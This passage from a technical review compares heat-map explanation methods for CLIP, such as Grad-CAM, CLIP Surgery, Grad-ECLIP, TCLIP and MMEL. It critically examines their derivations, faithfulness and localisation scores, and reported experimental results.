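Retraining also takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues used confidence drop and increase instead. A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different model. If a boat can be recognized from either its hull or the water, a model that relied on the water can learn to use the hull once the water is removed. Its loss would then barely rise, even though the original model's map was correct.

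### Scrambling the model's weights

A simpler check is to leave the image unchanged and replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time from the last layer to the first, recomputing the heat map after each step. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that several popular methods produced similar-looking maps even after the weights had become random. A map that still looks similar after the weights are randomized does not describe the model, and may instead trace features of the image, such as edges.

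Wang and colleagues ran the check on CLIP, and the M2IB maps changed as they scrambled more layers. The change was larger once the scrambling reached the ninth layer, where M2IB intervenes. They judged this from example maps, without measuring similarity numerically.

A map that changes when the model's weights change meets only a minimum requirement. A method could turn the weights into a meaningless pattern and still pass, because different weights would give a different pattern. Failing the check can therefore rule a method out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the map highlights the right region.

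### How far the measures agree

These measures rank methods somewhat differently, which suggests that not all of them capture faithfulness well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on web photographs, M2IB came first on all three image measures, but the order of the other methods varied. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes, was almost level with M2IB on confidence drop (1.12 against 1.11) but far behind on retraining (3.2% against 10.6%).

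For captions, Kernel SHAP, another masking method, had the highest confidence increase at 46.9%, compared with 38.6% for M2IB. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods can try most of the possible masks on a short text and find those that raise the score. In effect, they search for the result that the test measures. M2IB did better than Kernel SHAP in the retraining test, by 60.4% to 47.5%.

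Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, found similar reversals. On photographs with annotated objects, Zhu and colleagues' method had a lower image drop than M2IB (0.72 against 0.84) and a higher increase (48.2% against 45.5%), but a lower IoU (12.0% against 14.2%). IoU measures plausibility, so this difference is unsurprising, but two scores modelled on the retraining test also produced opposite rankings. On web photographs, Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their gradients, scored higher than M2IB on one (57.0 against 49.0) and lower on the other (57.3 against 68.2).

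The broadest recent comparison that includes CLIP is the CVPR workshop benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues. It covers eleven methods, three models, ImageNet and ten medical datasets. Several methods are variants of integrated gradients (IG), which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and occlusion hides one small square at a time. The table gives the results for CLIP on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ranks in brackets. PIC (performance information curve) is similar to insertion. It starts from a blurred image and plots the model's confidence against the amount of information restored, instead of the number of pixels.

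| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | PIC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG + SmoothGrad | 0.397 (1) | 0.068 (5=) | 0.541 (4) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.384 (2) | 0.248 (11) | 0.595 (1) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.360 (3) | 0.067 (4) | 0.581 (2) |
| Guided IG | 0.307 (4) | 0.065 (2) | 0.399 (11) |
| IG | 0.298 (5) | 0.068 (5=) | 0.482 (7) |
| IG-IDGI | 0.295 (6) | 0.062 (1) | 0.538 (5) |
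| Occlusion | 0.289 (7) | 0.145 (10) | 0.566 (3) |
| Blur IG | 0.268 (8) | 0.066 (3) | 0.494 (6) |
| Plain gradients | 0.173 (9=) | 0.093 (7=) | 0.463 (8=) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.173 (9=) | 0.093 (7=) | 0.463 (8=) |
| Random-direction IG | 0.165 (11) | 0.106 (9) | 0.422 (10) |

Grad-CAM ranks second on insertion, first on PIC and last on deletion. Guided IG ranks second on deletion and last on PIC. The rank correlation between insertion and deletion, calculated from these averages, is only 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the ranks mean little because the best six deletion scores lie between 0.062 and 0.068.

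Much of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and occlusion, the two methods with coarse maps. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.56. Both methods have worse deletion scores than random-direction IG, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound. They attribute a similar pattern on another model to Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which restore confidence quickly but include a lot of irrelevant area. Another possible explanation, based on the unnatural-input objection, is that deleting the scattered pixels highlighted by finer maps damages the whole picture, which lowers confidence whether or not those pixels were the evidence. Testing random maps as coarse as each method's would help separate the two explanations.

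The comparison by Zhao and colleagues fits the second explanation. All eight methods they compare start from values for whole patches, and the rank correlation between insertion and deletion on ImageNet is 0.71. Grad-ECLIP came first on both, though CLIPSurgery nearly matched it on insertion (0.383 against 0.384). On deletion, CLIPSurgery came third, with 0.312 against Grad-ECLIP's 0.246. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIPSurgery giving nearly uniform values across the object, so the first deletions often miss the most important pixels. M2IB came fourth on insertion and sixth on deletion, despite its strong results on the measures that Wang and colleagues chose.

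Kowsar and colleagues also measured how much each map changes when the image changes slightly. On CLIP, SmoothGrad was the least stable method, although it had good insertion and deletion scores. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a map is faithful to the model, because a map made without using the model could also be perfectly stable.

Their overall rankings need more caution than the individual scores. The main paper gives SmoothGrad the best average rank for CLIP on ImageNet, at 2.83, and recommends it for natural images. The supplementary table gives it 5.50, behind four other methods, and its ranks on the six measures listed there do average to that figure. One of the six, AIC, should record whether the model classifies the restored image correctly, but its values are identical to those for PIC, so the average counts the same result twice.

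Across all datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first for a convolutional network (ResNet-50), Grad-CAM for a standard vision transformer and occlusion for CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two models to training, reasoning that they share an architecture. But the supplement lists 16-pixel patches for the standard transformer and 32-pixel patches for CLIP, so patch size could also have contributed.

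They also discarded CLIP's text encoder and computed every map from the image encoder alone. The benchmark therefore shows how these methods behave on a classifier built from CLIP's image encoder, but not how well they explain a match between an image and a text.

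## Heat maps conditioned on text in dual-encoder models

A dual encoder such as CLIP compares image and text only at the end, so the image encoder does the same computation whatever the caption is. A heat map can therefore depend on the caption only through that comparison. Some methods compare each image patch directly with the text vector. Others use gradients or masked copies of the image to find which internal features affect the matching score.

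*gScoreCAM*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, gives a clear example of a heat map that changes with the caption. It compares photographs of an apple with and without a paper label reading "iPod". Adding the label cut the probability that CLIP gave to "Granny Smith" from 85.6% to 0.1% and raised that of "iPod" from 0.4% to 99.7%. The map for "Granny Smith" still highlighted the apple, while the map for "iPod" highlighted the label. Such a map shows which part of the image supports a caption, but not how strong that support is or which caption the model gives the highest probability.

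### Attention and relevance propagation

The simplest map shows the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers to trace how information could flow from the patches to the class token. Neither method uses the text vector, so each produces the same map for an image whatever the caption. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) add that rollout ignores the non-linear steps between layers and may not separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. They also observe that raw attention often peaks at a few background positions.

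Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, made the map depend on the output. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products and averages them over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). It then accumulates the results from layer to layer:

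$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Here $A$ is a layer's attention matrix, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $R$ records how relevant each token is to every token. At the start, each token is relevant only to itself. The method also covers models with layers in which image and text tokens attend to each other, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains, but CLIP has no such layers. Later papers call the method GAME, Bi-Modal, HilaCAM or CheferCAM.

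The gradient depends on the caption, so this map does too. But the map still multiplies the gradient by the attention weights, so a patch that receives almost no attention stays dark no matter how much it otherwise matters. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) also found that the map is sometimes muddled when an image contains several labelled objects.

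### Grad-CAM and gScoreCAM

Researchers developed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, in which each feature channel $k$ is a grid of activations $A^k$. The method averages the gradient of the output $y$ over the grid to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

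$H$ and $W$ are the grid's height and width, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. For CLIP, $y$ is the matching score.

A transformer has no such grid, so users have to build one from the patch tokens. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts well over 100 plausible maps for a single image and class, depending on the layer, the point within the layer and the way of averaging the gradients. A paper that reports only "Grad-CAM on CLIP" has therefore not specified which map it used. Some of the example maps mark the object, while others look almost inverted. Maps from the final layer can be nearly blank, because only the class token goes on to the output, which leaves the patch tokens with no gradient. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that had applied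 it to transformers.

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the second-to-last layer of transformer versions of CLIP, and the results are poor. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) subtracted each heat map's average value outside the object from its average value on the object. For Grad-CAM, the difference was negative on all four datasets, so the maps had higher average values on the background than on the object.

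Score-CAM weights each channel by the model's score instead of by gradients. To get that score, it enlarges the channel to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it and runs the model on the result. One convolutional version of CLIP has 3,072 channels in its last layer, so a single map took 56 seconds. Chen and colleagues' gScoreCAM ranks the channels by their average gradient and tests only the top 300, which reduced the time to 7.4 seconds.

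The gScoreCAM paper tested the maps on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, by drawing a box from each map. gScoreCAM placed 20.8% of boxes correctly, compared with 20.4% for Score-CAM and 11.6% for Grad-CAM. However, using 300 randomly chosen channels reached 18.6%. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore comes from measuring scores on masked images, and the choice of channels contributes little. On a transformer version of CLIP, gScoreCAM fell to 12.7%, about the same as Chefer and colleagues' method at 12.8%. The paper states that gScoreCAM does not carry over well to transformers.

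### Comparing patches with the text

A similarity map scores each patch by the cosine similarity between its final token and the text vector. These maps tend to be inverted, with higher scores on the background than on the object. Li and colleagues found this pattern in the average scores for all five CLIP image encoders they tried, on all four datasets. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) reports the same for a larger CLIP model with 576 patches per image, where patches of the object described in the text ranked near the bottom in similarity to it. CLIP's training matches only the class token to the text, not the final patch tokens.

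Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, found a better set of patch features for their method MaskCLIP. Their reasoning starts from the last attention layer, whose output is a weighted sum of value vectors followed by a linear map $\mathcal{F}$. Because the map is linear, it can move inside the sum:

$$\mathcal{F}\left(\sum_i a_i v_i\right) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathcal{F}(v_i)$$

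where $a_i$ is the attention weight of position $i$. Each $\mathcal{F}(v_i)$ is thus an ingredient of the output that CLIP trains to match text, so it should be comparable with the text vector. MaskCLIP discards the queries and keys and compares every $\mathcal{F}(v_i)$ with the text.

Zhou, Loy and Dai built MaskCLIP to divide images into labelled regions, and *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) notes that it remains a common reference method for that task. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) describes MaskCLIP's maps as noisy. MaskCLIP also has a weakness as an explanation, because it drops $a_i$, the part of the sum that measures how much the layer took from each patch.

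CLIP Surgery, by Li and colleagues, changes the attention operation itself. It compares values with values instead of queries with keys, so that each patch draws on patches with similar content. It does this in a second path through the later layers and omits their feed-forward networks, whose outputs lay far from the matching text vectors. Finally, it subtracts features that respond to any text. Li and colleagues noticed that much of the noise also appears with an empty caption, so for a single caption they subtract the features for the empty string.

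These changes raised the IoU on one set of ImageNet photographs from 27.9% to 62.4%. On another dataset, changing only the attention in the last layer raised the difference between object and background from -16.7 to 29.1 percentage points, and the full method raised it to 34.3.

Li and colleagues present the result as an explanation of the original CLIP because they reuse its parameters without any training. But the original CLIP never compares values with values when computing a score, so a patch can be bright in the map merely because it resembles other patches of the object. Zhao and colleagues object to such changes to the model and try to derive a map from the score itself.

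### The derivation of Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP uses the fact that each attention layer adds its output to the class token. Zhao and colleagues number the layers backwards, so that the last layer is $t=0$. If $o_{cls}^{(t)}$ is what layer $t$ adds, $x_{cls}^{(N)}$ is the class token before the first of the $N$ layers, and $P$ is the projection to the image vector, then

$$F_I \approx \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} P\left(o_{cls}^{(t)}\right) + P\left(x_{cls}^{(N)}\right)$$

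The relation is approximate because it treats every step after attention as linear, while a real layer also passes the token through a nonlinear feed-forward network.

When the image and text vectors have length one, the score is the sum of their products channel by channel, so it splits into the same parts. Each layer contributes approximately $F_T\,P(o_{cls}^{(t)})^{T}$. The next step takes the last layer alone and approximates its part of the score by a weighted sum of the channels of its output:

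$$f(o_{cls}) \approx \sum_c w_c\, o_{cls}[c]$$

Zhao and colleagues choose the weights so that this sum has the same gradient as the score, which gives

$$w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}[c]}$$

A channel has a large positive weight if a small increase in it would raise the match. The caption enters the map at this point. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the image vector is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial F_I} = \frac{1}{\|F_I\|}\left(\frac{F_T}{\|F_T\|} - S\,\frac{F_I}{\|F_I\|}\right)$$

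and backpropagation carries it back to the attention output. A new caption changes $F_T$ and therefore the channel weights, while everything the image encoder computed stays the same.

The attention output is itself a sum over positions, $o_{cls} = \sum_i a_i v_i$, with $a_i$ the softmax weight. Substituting this gives each patch its own term:

$$S \approx \sum_i \sum_c w_c\, a_i\, v_{ic}$$

where $v_{ic}$ is channel $c$ of the value vector at position $i$. In the last step, Zhao and colleagues replace $a_i$ with a gentler spatial weight, which rescales the query-key similarities so that the lowest in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

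$$\lambda_i = \frac{q_{cls}k_i^{T} - \min_j q_{cls}k_j^{T}}{\max_j q_{cls}k_j^{T} - \min_j q_{cls}k_j^{T}}, \qquad H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\right)$$

The same steps applied to the text encoder, starting from its end-of-sentence token, give an importance value for each word.

The values $H_i$ do not add up to the matching score, because the weights match only the score's gradient and $\lambda_i$ is not the weight the model used. Grad-ECLIP also scores every patch separately, while MMEL, Imran and Lee's method, adds relations between regions.

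### Two patches and two channels

This example uses two patches from a larger image, one on a dog and one on a frisbee, in a layer with only two channels. The dog patch has the values (2, 0.5) and the frisbee patch has (0.5, 3). Across the whole image, the query-key similarities range from 0 to 10 after division by $\sqrt{C}$. They are 9 for the dog patch and 5 for the frisbee patch, so $\lambda$ is 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. The channel weights in the table are invented examples of what backpropagation might return for each caption.

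| Caption | Channel weights | Dog patch | Frisbee patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (0.3, -0.1) | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 | 0.5 × -0.15, set to 0 |
| "frisbee" | (-0.1, 0.3) | 0.9 × -0.05, set to 0 | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 |
| "dog with a frisbee" | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.450 | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.350 |

In the first row, for example, the dog patch has a value of 0.3 × 2 - 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 before the spatial weight is applied. The map highlights the dog or the frisbee, depending on which the caption names, and highlights both for the longer caption.

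Softmax weights would change the third row considerably. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each similarity, so the dog patch would get $e^{9-5}$, or about 55, times the weight of the frisbee patch. The frisbee patch's final value would be 1/39 of the dog patch's, so it would look dark even though its content fits the caption better.

### One layer and a gentler spatial weight

Zhao and colleagues replace the softmax because in CLIP it puts nearly all the weight on a few positions, and a map that uses it looks the same as raw attention, whatever the caption. Removing the spatial weight $\lambda_i$ altogether gives a usable map with more noise around the object. On ImageNet, insertion minus deletion was 0.137 with the weight and 0.118 without it. On image retrieval with COCO captions, where CLIP must find the photograph that belongs to a caption, the figures were 0.033 and 0.001.

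However, the replacement weakens the derivation. If the softmax gives a patch almost no weight, that position contributes almost nothing to the class token in the last layer, yet $\lambda_i$ may still be 0.5. The replacement could be defended on the grounds that patch tokens have already exchanged information in earlier layers. The few positions with large weights in the last layer may then hold content from elsewhere in the image, which would make the softmax weights a poor guide to where that content came from. But this defence would make $\lambda_i$ a rule of thumb that works well in tests, rather than a consequence of how the score arises.

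Zhao and colleagues also run the attention layer with a single head instead of CLIP's twelve. With all twelve heads, their example maps highlight some of the surroundings along with the named object, and Zhao and colleagues prefer the cleaner single-head maps. But CLIP uses all twelve heads to compute its score, so those surroundings may be part of the evidence. Their objection that CLIP Surgery alters the model therefore also applies to Grad-ECLIP, though less strongly.

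Adding the maps of more layers made the results much worse, although it should have made the explanation more complete, since every layer contributes to the score according to the derivation. The table shows insertion minus deletion on COCO image retrieval when the map combines the last few layers of the image encoder.

| Layers combined | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.033 | 0.027 | -0.044 | -0.183 | -0.141 | -0.147 |

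Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to earlier layers, which carry less information about meaning and add noise. The linear approximation may also contribute, since an early layer's output passes through many more non-linear steps before it reaches the score. In the text encoder, the difference instead rose from -0.006 with one layer to 0.030 with eight, then fell to 0.013 with all twelve.

The advantage of a single layer may not extend to larger models. Bousselham and colleagues' method, LeGrad, computes a score at every layer $l$ by comparing the average of that layer's tokens with the text vector. It takes the gradient of this score $s^l$ with respect to the layer's attention weights, keeps the positive part, and averages over heads, tokens and layers:

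$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads},\,i}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{ij}}\right)^+$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of heads and $n$ the number of patches. Unlike Chefer and colleagues' method, it does not multiply the gradient by the attention weight.

Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad by covering the least important parts of the image first. LeGrad did best with few layers on a CLIP model of the size that Zhao and colleagues used, but improved with more layers on two larger models. Bousselham and colleagues conclude that larger models build up the class token over more of their depth. LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and LeGrad's layer scores include the patch tokens, so they are not CLIP's own score. Still, anyone applying Grad-ECLIP to a larger CLIP model would need to repeat the layer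 test.

### Results and the disagreement between measures

On ImageNet, Grad-ECLIP had the best deletion score (0.246) and insertion score (0.384) of the eight methods. Its lead over CLIP Surgery on insertion was tiny, and CLIP Surgery scored higher (0.373 against 0.367) when the caption was the class that CLIP predicted instead of the correct one. Grad-ECLIP led on deletion with either caption. On COCO image retrieval, MaskCLIP came second at 0.010, and CLIP Surgery scored -0.037.

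Zhao and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The table gives results for 12,419 of these photographs.

| Method | Pointing game | Relevance mass | Average precision | Pixel accuracy | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.288 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.252 | 0.011 |
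| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.405 | 0.546 | 0.125 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.407 | 0.477 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.461 | 0.755 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.706 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda_i$ | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.516 | 0.737 | 0.331 |

Grad-ECLIP scores higher than CLIP Surgery on the pointing game (0.890 versus 0.576) but lower on mask IoU (0.287 versus 0.347). CLIP Surgery's nearly uniform values keep much of the object above the cut-off, while Grad-ECLIP's maps concentrate on the most influential parts, leaving the rest of the object below it. The last row supports this explanation, since without the spatial weight, Grad-ECLIP's maps spread further over the object, IoU rises and the pointing score falls.

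CLIP Surgery also places high values outside the object, which lowers its scores on the other measures. Grad-ECLIP leads on average precision, which needs no cut-off. This suggests that its maps separate object from background better overall, and that choosing a cut-off for each method could narrow or reverse the gap in IoU. The pixel accuracy column seems to measure coverage too. Raw attention marks almost nothing, so it would have scored far above 0.028 if pixel accuracy gave full credit for unmarked background.

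Most of Grad-ECLIP's improvement over MaskCLIP seems to come from the gradient. Both methods start from the last layer's value vectors, and even without its spatial weight, Grad-ECLIP passes the pointing game about twice as often as MaskCLIP.

IoU figures also differ greatly between papers, even on similar photographs. For Grad-CAM, Zhao and colleagues report an IoU of 12.5%, Li and colleagues 28.6%, and Bousselham and colleagues 44.5%. For Chefer and colleagues' method, the same three papers report 8.9%, 43.4% and 47.5%, so Grad-CAM scores higher in the first paper and lower in the other two. The papers use different selections of images, and Bousselham and colleagues use a CLIP model with different training data. Wall and colleagues list many possible versions of Grad-CAM, which could add to the spread.

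Zhao and colleagues call such localisation tests "mainly a rationalization of the CLIP prediction, rather than a faithfulness metric". LeGrad's results show how far localisation and faithfulness can diverge. On a dataset with more than 5,000 kinds of object, its overlap score was 48.4%, about five times the 9.4% for TextSpan, a method that adds up how well intermediate features match the text. But LeGrad was almost no better at identifying what the model relied on. When Bousselham and colleagues removed parts of ImageNet photographs in order of importance, average accuracy was 14.0% for LeGrad and 14.3% for TextSpan with the most important parts removed first, and 52.3% and 52.8% with the least important removed first.

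Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their maps help people predict what CLIP will do. They showed 34 participants photographs, each with two captions, and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Each participant judged five photographs without explanations and then five others with Grad-ECLIP maps over the image and the words. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0% (paired test, t(33) = 1.904, p = 0.032).

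This p-value is one-sided, so it includes only the chance of an improvement this large. The usual two-sided value is about 0.066, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The gain is about 0.6 of a photograph per person. Practice may account for part of it, because everyone judged the photographs without explanations first. The researchers switched the photographs between the two conditions, which rules out an easier set of pictures as the cause. No group saw maps from another method, so even a stronger result would not show that Grad-ECLIP's maps in particular were needed.

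### Adjectives, verbs and absent attributes

Adding a word to the caption can change which regions the heat map highlights, or only how strongly it highlights them. In a picture of three toys, Grad-ECLIP's map for "toy" covers all of them, and adding a colour narrows it to the toy of that colour. Adding "young" to "horse" makes the young horse brighter but leaves the other horses highlighted. Verbs add the body parts involved in the action. For example, "feed" highlights people's hands as well as the sheep.

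When the attribute is absent from the picture, the map for the phrase usually highlights the object named by the noun. For a picture of horses, none of them white, the map for "white" is blank, but the map for "white horse" covers the horses and looks much like the map for "horse". A reader who saw only the map for "white horse" could easily conclude that CLIP had found one. The matching score is a weak sign of the mismatch, since it was usually a little lower for such phrases than for the noun alone, and mostly higher for phrases that fit the picture.

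Zhao and colleagues tested this pattern on 60 COCO photographs, half with adjectives and half with verbs. They compared the map for each phrase with combinations of the maps for its words. For matching adjectives, adding the two word maps gave an average cosine similarity of 0.975 with the phrase map. Taking the higher value at each position gave 0.962, and multiplying the maps gave 0.787. They infer that CLIP separates a phrase into words and attends to each one.

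This result may have a simpler explanation in Grad-ECLIP's formula, where the channel weights are linear in the text vector and nothing else in the map depends on the text. If CLIP's text vector for "young horse" is roughly a weighted sum of those for "young" and "horse", the phrase map must be the same weighted sum of the word maps, apart from the negative values that ReLU removes. The third row of the worked example illustrates this, since its channel weights are the sum of those in the two rows above. The result is therefore good evidence about how the text encoder combines words, but it doesn't show that the image encoder treats the words separately, because the image encoder never receives them.

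In a further test on 50 computer-generated scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders, Zhao and colleagues compared the map for an attribute word with outlines of the objects that have the attribute. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the similarity, which suggests that CLIP makes little use of location words.

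The order of the attributes is less certain. Cosine similarity depends on the area of the outlined objects, so even a uniform map would score lower for "small" than for "large", and the results don't include a uniform map as a baseline. The correlation between maps and outlines, which a uniform map cannot raise, was only 0.04 for colour and lower for everything else.

The word maps suggest the same conclusion. Among the 1,000 most common words in a set of COCO captions, those that people rate as more concrete had higher average importance, and concreteness accounted for about a third of the variation in importance ($r^2 = 0.32$).

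### A separate map for each word

Grad-ECLIP's map for "holding" comes from a caption containing only that word, so it does not show what "holding" contributes within a sentence, where the other words also shape the text vector. In models whose text tokens attend to image patches, each word has its own row of attention weights over the image, and Wall and colleagues show how to turn these rows into one Grad-CAM map per word. CLIP has no such rows, so recent methods link words to patches by other means.

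Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, project the final token of every word and every image patch into the space where CLIP compares images with text, then compute the cosine for each word-patch pair. This gives each word its own map. Their method, TCLIP, repeats this for 25 slightly shifted copies of the image, averages the maps after discarding extreme values, and darkens everything below an automatically chosen cut-off. For "a woman with her dog and cat", it produces separate maps for the woman, the dog and the cat, while the map for "with" highlights an area between the woman and her pets.

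On ImageNet-S, TCLIP had a mask IoU of 0.382 and an average precision of 0.630, both higher than any method in the table above. Khan and Lee also claim the best pointing score, 0.775, but they left Grad-ECLIP, which scored 0.890, out of that comparison. Grad-ECLIP also had a higher relevance mass, 0.600 against TCLIP's 0.445. TCLIP's IoU is more impressive because it used a CLIP model with larger patches, though the shifted copies recover some of the lost detail.

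TCLIP's maps are less directly related to the matching score than the earlier similarity maps, because the score isn't computed directly from either the final patch tokens or the final word tokens. Khan and Lee report no deletion or insertion tests, which might show a connection. They also don't explain why comparing patch tokens with word tokens should avoid the inverted maps that Li and colleagues found when they compared the same kind of patch token with the vector for the whole text.

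A word token in CLIP can also carry information about other words, because the text encoder lets each word attend to the words before it. In "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", for example, the token for "cube" may carry information about the cylinder. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) uses this caption to show how refining the text tokens sharpens the map for "red". It then averages each word's similarity over its best-matching patches and combines the words into a new matching score. Because the method computes this score from the word maps, the maps show what went into it, but they do not explain the original CLIP's score.

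To link a word to an image region using CLIP's similarity score, a method must measure how the two jointly affect that score. FIxLIP, the method in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), does this by masking words and image regions in combination. It can then draw a heat map for any word in the context of the full caption.

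## Adding relations between image regions to a gradient map

Grad-ECLIP scores each patch without comparing it with the other patches. For the caption "a dog behind a car", its map can highlight the dog and the car, but it cannot represent "behind". Imran and Lee add that such maps tend to show only the most prominent object. Their Multi-Modal Explainable Learning framework (MMEL), published in September 2025, starts from the Grad-ECLIP map and raises each patch's value according to how the patch relates to the rest of the image. They want the map to show secondary objects and relations as well as the main object.

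### From patch similarities to a new map

After computing the Grad-ECLIP map, MMEL takes the patches' query vectors from the layers of the image encoder. It makes three copies of each vector $x$, multiplied by $s$ = 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, which Imran and Lee describe as three semantic scales. A small network then transforms every copy:

$$T(x) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)\right)$$

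$W_1$ doubles the length of the vector and $W_2$ restores it. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in the vector so that they have a fixed mean and spread. MMEL then compares every patch $i$ with every patch $j$:

$$A^{(l,s)}_{ij} = w^{(l)}\,\frac{\cos\left(T(s x_i),\,T(s x_j)\right)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w^{(l)} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\theta^{(l)}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector and $w^{(l)}$ is the weight of layer $l$. The similarities yield a relation term $R_s$ for each patch, and the final map is

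$$E_{MMEL} = E_{GradECLIP}\cdot\left[1 + \alpha\,\sigma\left(\sum_s R_s\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Imran and Lee do not explain how they reduce a table of similarities between pairs of patches to one number per patch. They list a temperature of 0.1 and a "signal preservation factor" of 2.0, but neither appears in a formula. They also modify the Grad-ECLIP map itself by adding similarities between patches to the similarity between the class token and each patch, and they increase the contrast of the finished map.

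### The limits of a multiplier

With $\alpha = 2$, the setting in the experiments, every patch's value is multiplied by a number between 1 and 3. A patch at zero therefore stays at zero. Grad-ECLIP gives zero to every patch that counts against the match, so if it gives zero to all the patches of a secondary object, the relation term cannot make that object appear in the map.

Suppose the base map has 0.60 on a car, 0.25 on a dog and 0 on a traffic light. In the case most favourable to the smaller objects, the multiplier is close to 1 for the car and close to 3 for the other two, so the values become about 0.60, 0.75 and 0. The dog now ranks above the car, which would not happen if the dog's starting value were below 0.20, a third of the car's. If all three patches had the same multiplier, their order would not change, and the map would look the same after being rescaled to its maximum. Deletion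 and insertion scores depend only on the order, so MMEL can affect them only through differences between the multipliers.

Those differences may be small. Dividing a cosine by $\sqrt{d}$, with $d$ = 768, gives a number between -0.036 and 0.036. If MMEL averages these numbers over patches and layers, with the stated layer parameter of 1.0, the multiplier lies between 1.93 and 2.07, so it could reorder only patches whose base values are within about 7% of each other. If MMEL also divides the similarities by the temperature, the range widens to between 1.39 and 2.61. The relation term's effect therefore depends heavily on steps that the description omits.

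An average would also tend to favour large regions, although the purpose was to bring out small secondary objects. In a 14 by 14 grid, suppose that 120 patches show sky and six show a dog, and that each patch resembles only patches of its own kind. A sky patch then has an average similarity of 120/196, or 0.61, and a dog patch only 0.03, so the sky gets the larger multiplier.

MMEL computes the relation term from the image encoder's vectors alone, so the term does not depend on the caption. For the same image, "a dog behind a car" and "a car behind a dog" therefore get identical multipliers, and any difference between their maps must come from the underlying gradient map. Two patches with similar vectors may show the same material or parts of the same object, but that similarity does not indicate that one is behind the other.

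Other methods use patch similarity to spread a heat map instead of multiplying it. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2022) does this to divide images into labelled regions. It uses attention between patches as a measure of their similarity and passes heat-map values from each patch to similar ones, so a patch that started at zero can become bright. Wrongly highlighted patches also pass on their values, so the method draws boxes around the areas where the original map is strong and limits the spreading to them. Spreading may outline an object better, but, as with CLIP Surgery, resemblance alone can make a patch bright.

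### Scales and learned weights

Multiplying a vector by 0.5 leaves the grid with the same number of patches, each covering the same area, so it does not give a coarser view of the image. A coarser view would require averaging neighbouring patches or encoding a resized image.

If the two linear steps in $T$ have no bias terms (constants added to their outputs), the multiplication has no effect whatever. For any positive $s$,

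$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 s x) = s\,W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

and layer normalisation then removes the factor $s$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All three copies give the same similarities, so MMEL counts one relation term three times. With bias terms the copies do differ, because a fixed constant matters more when the vector is short, but that difference has nothing to do with the size of objects or regions.

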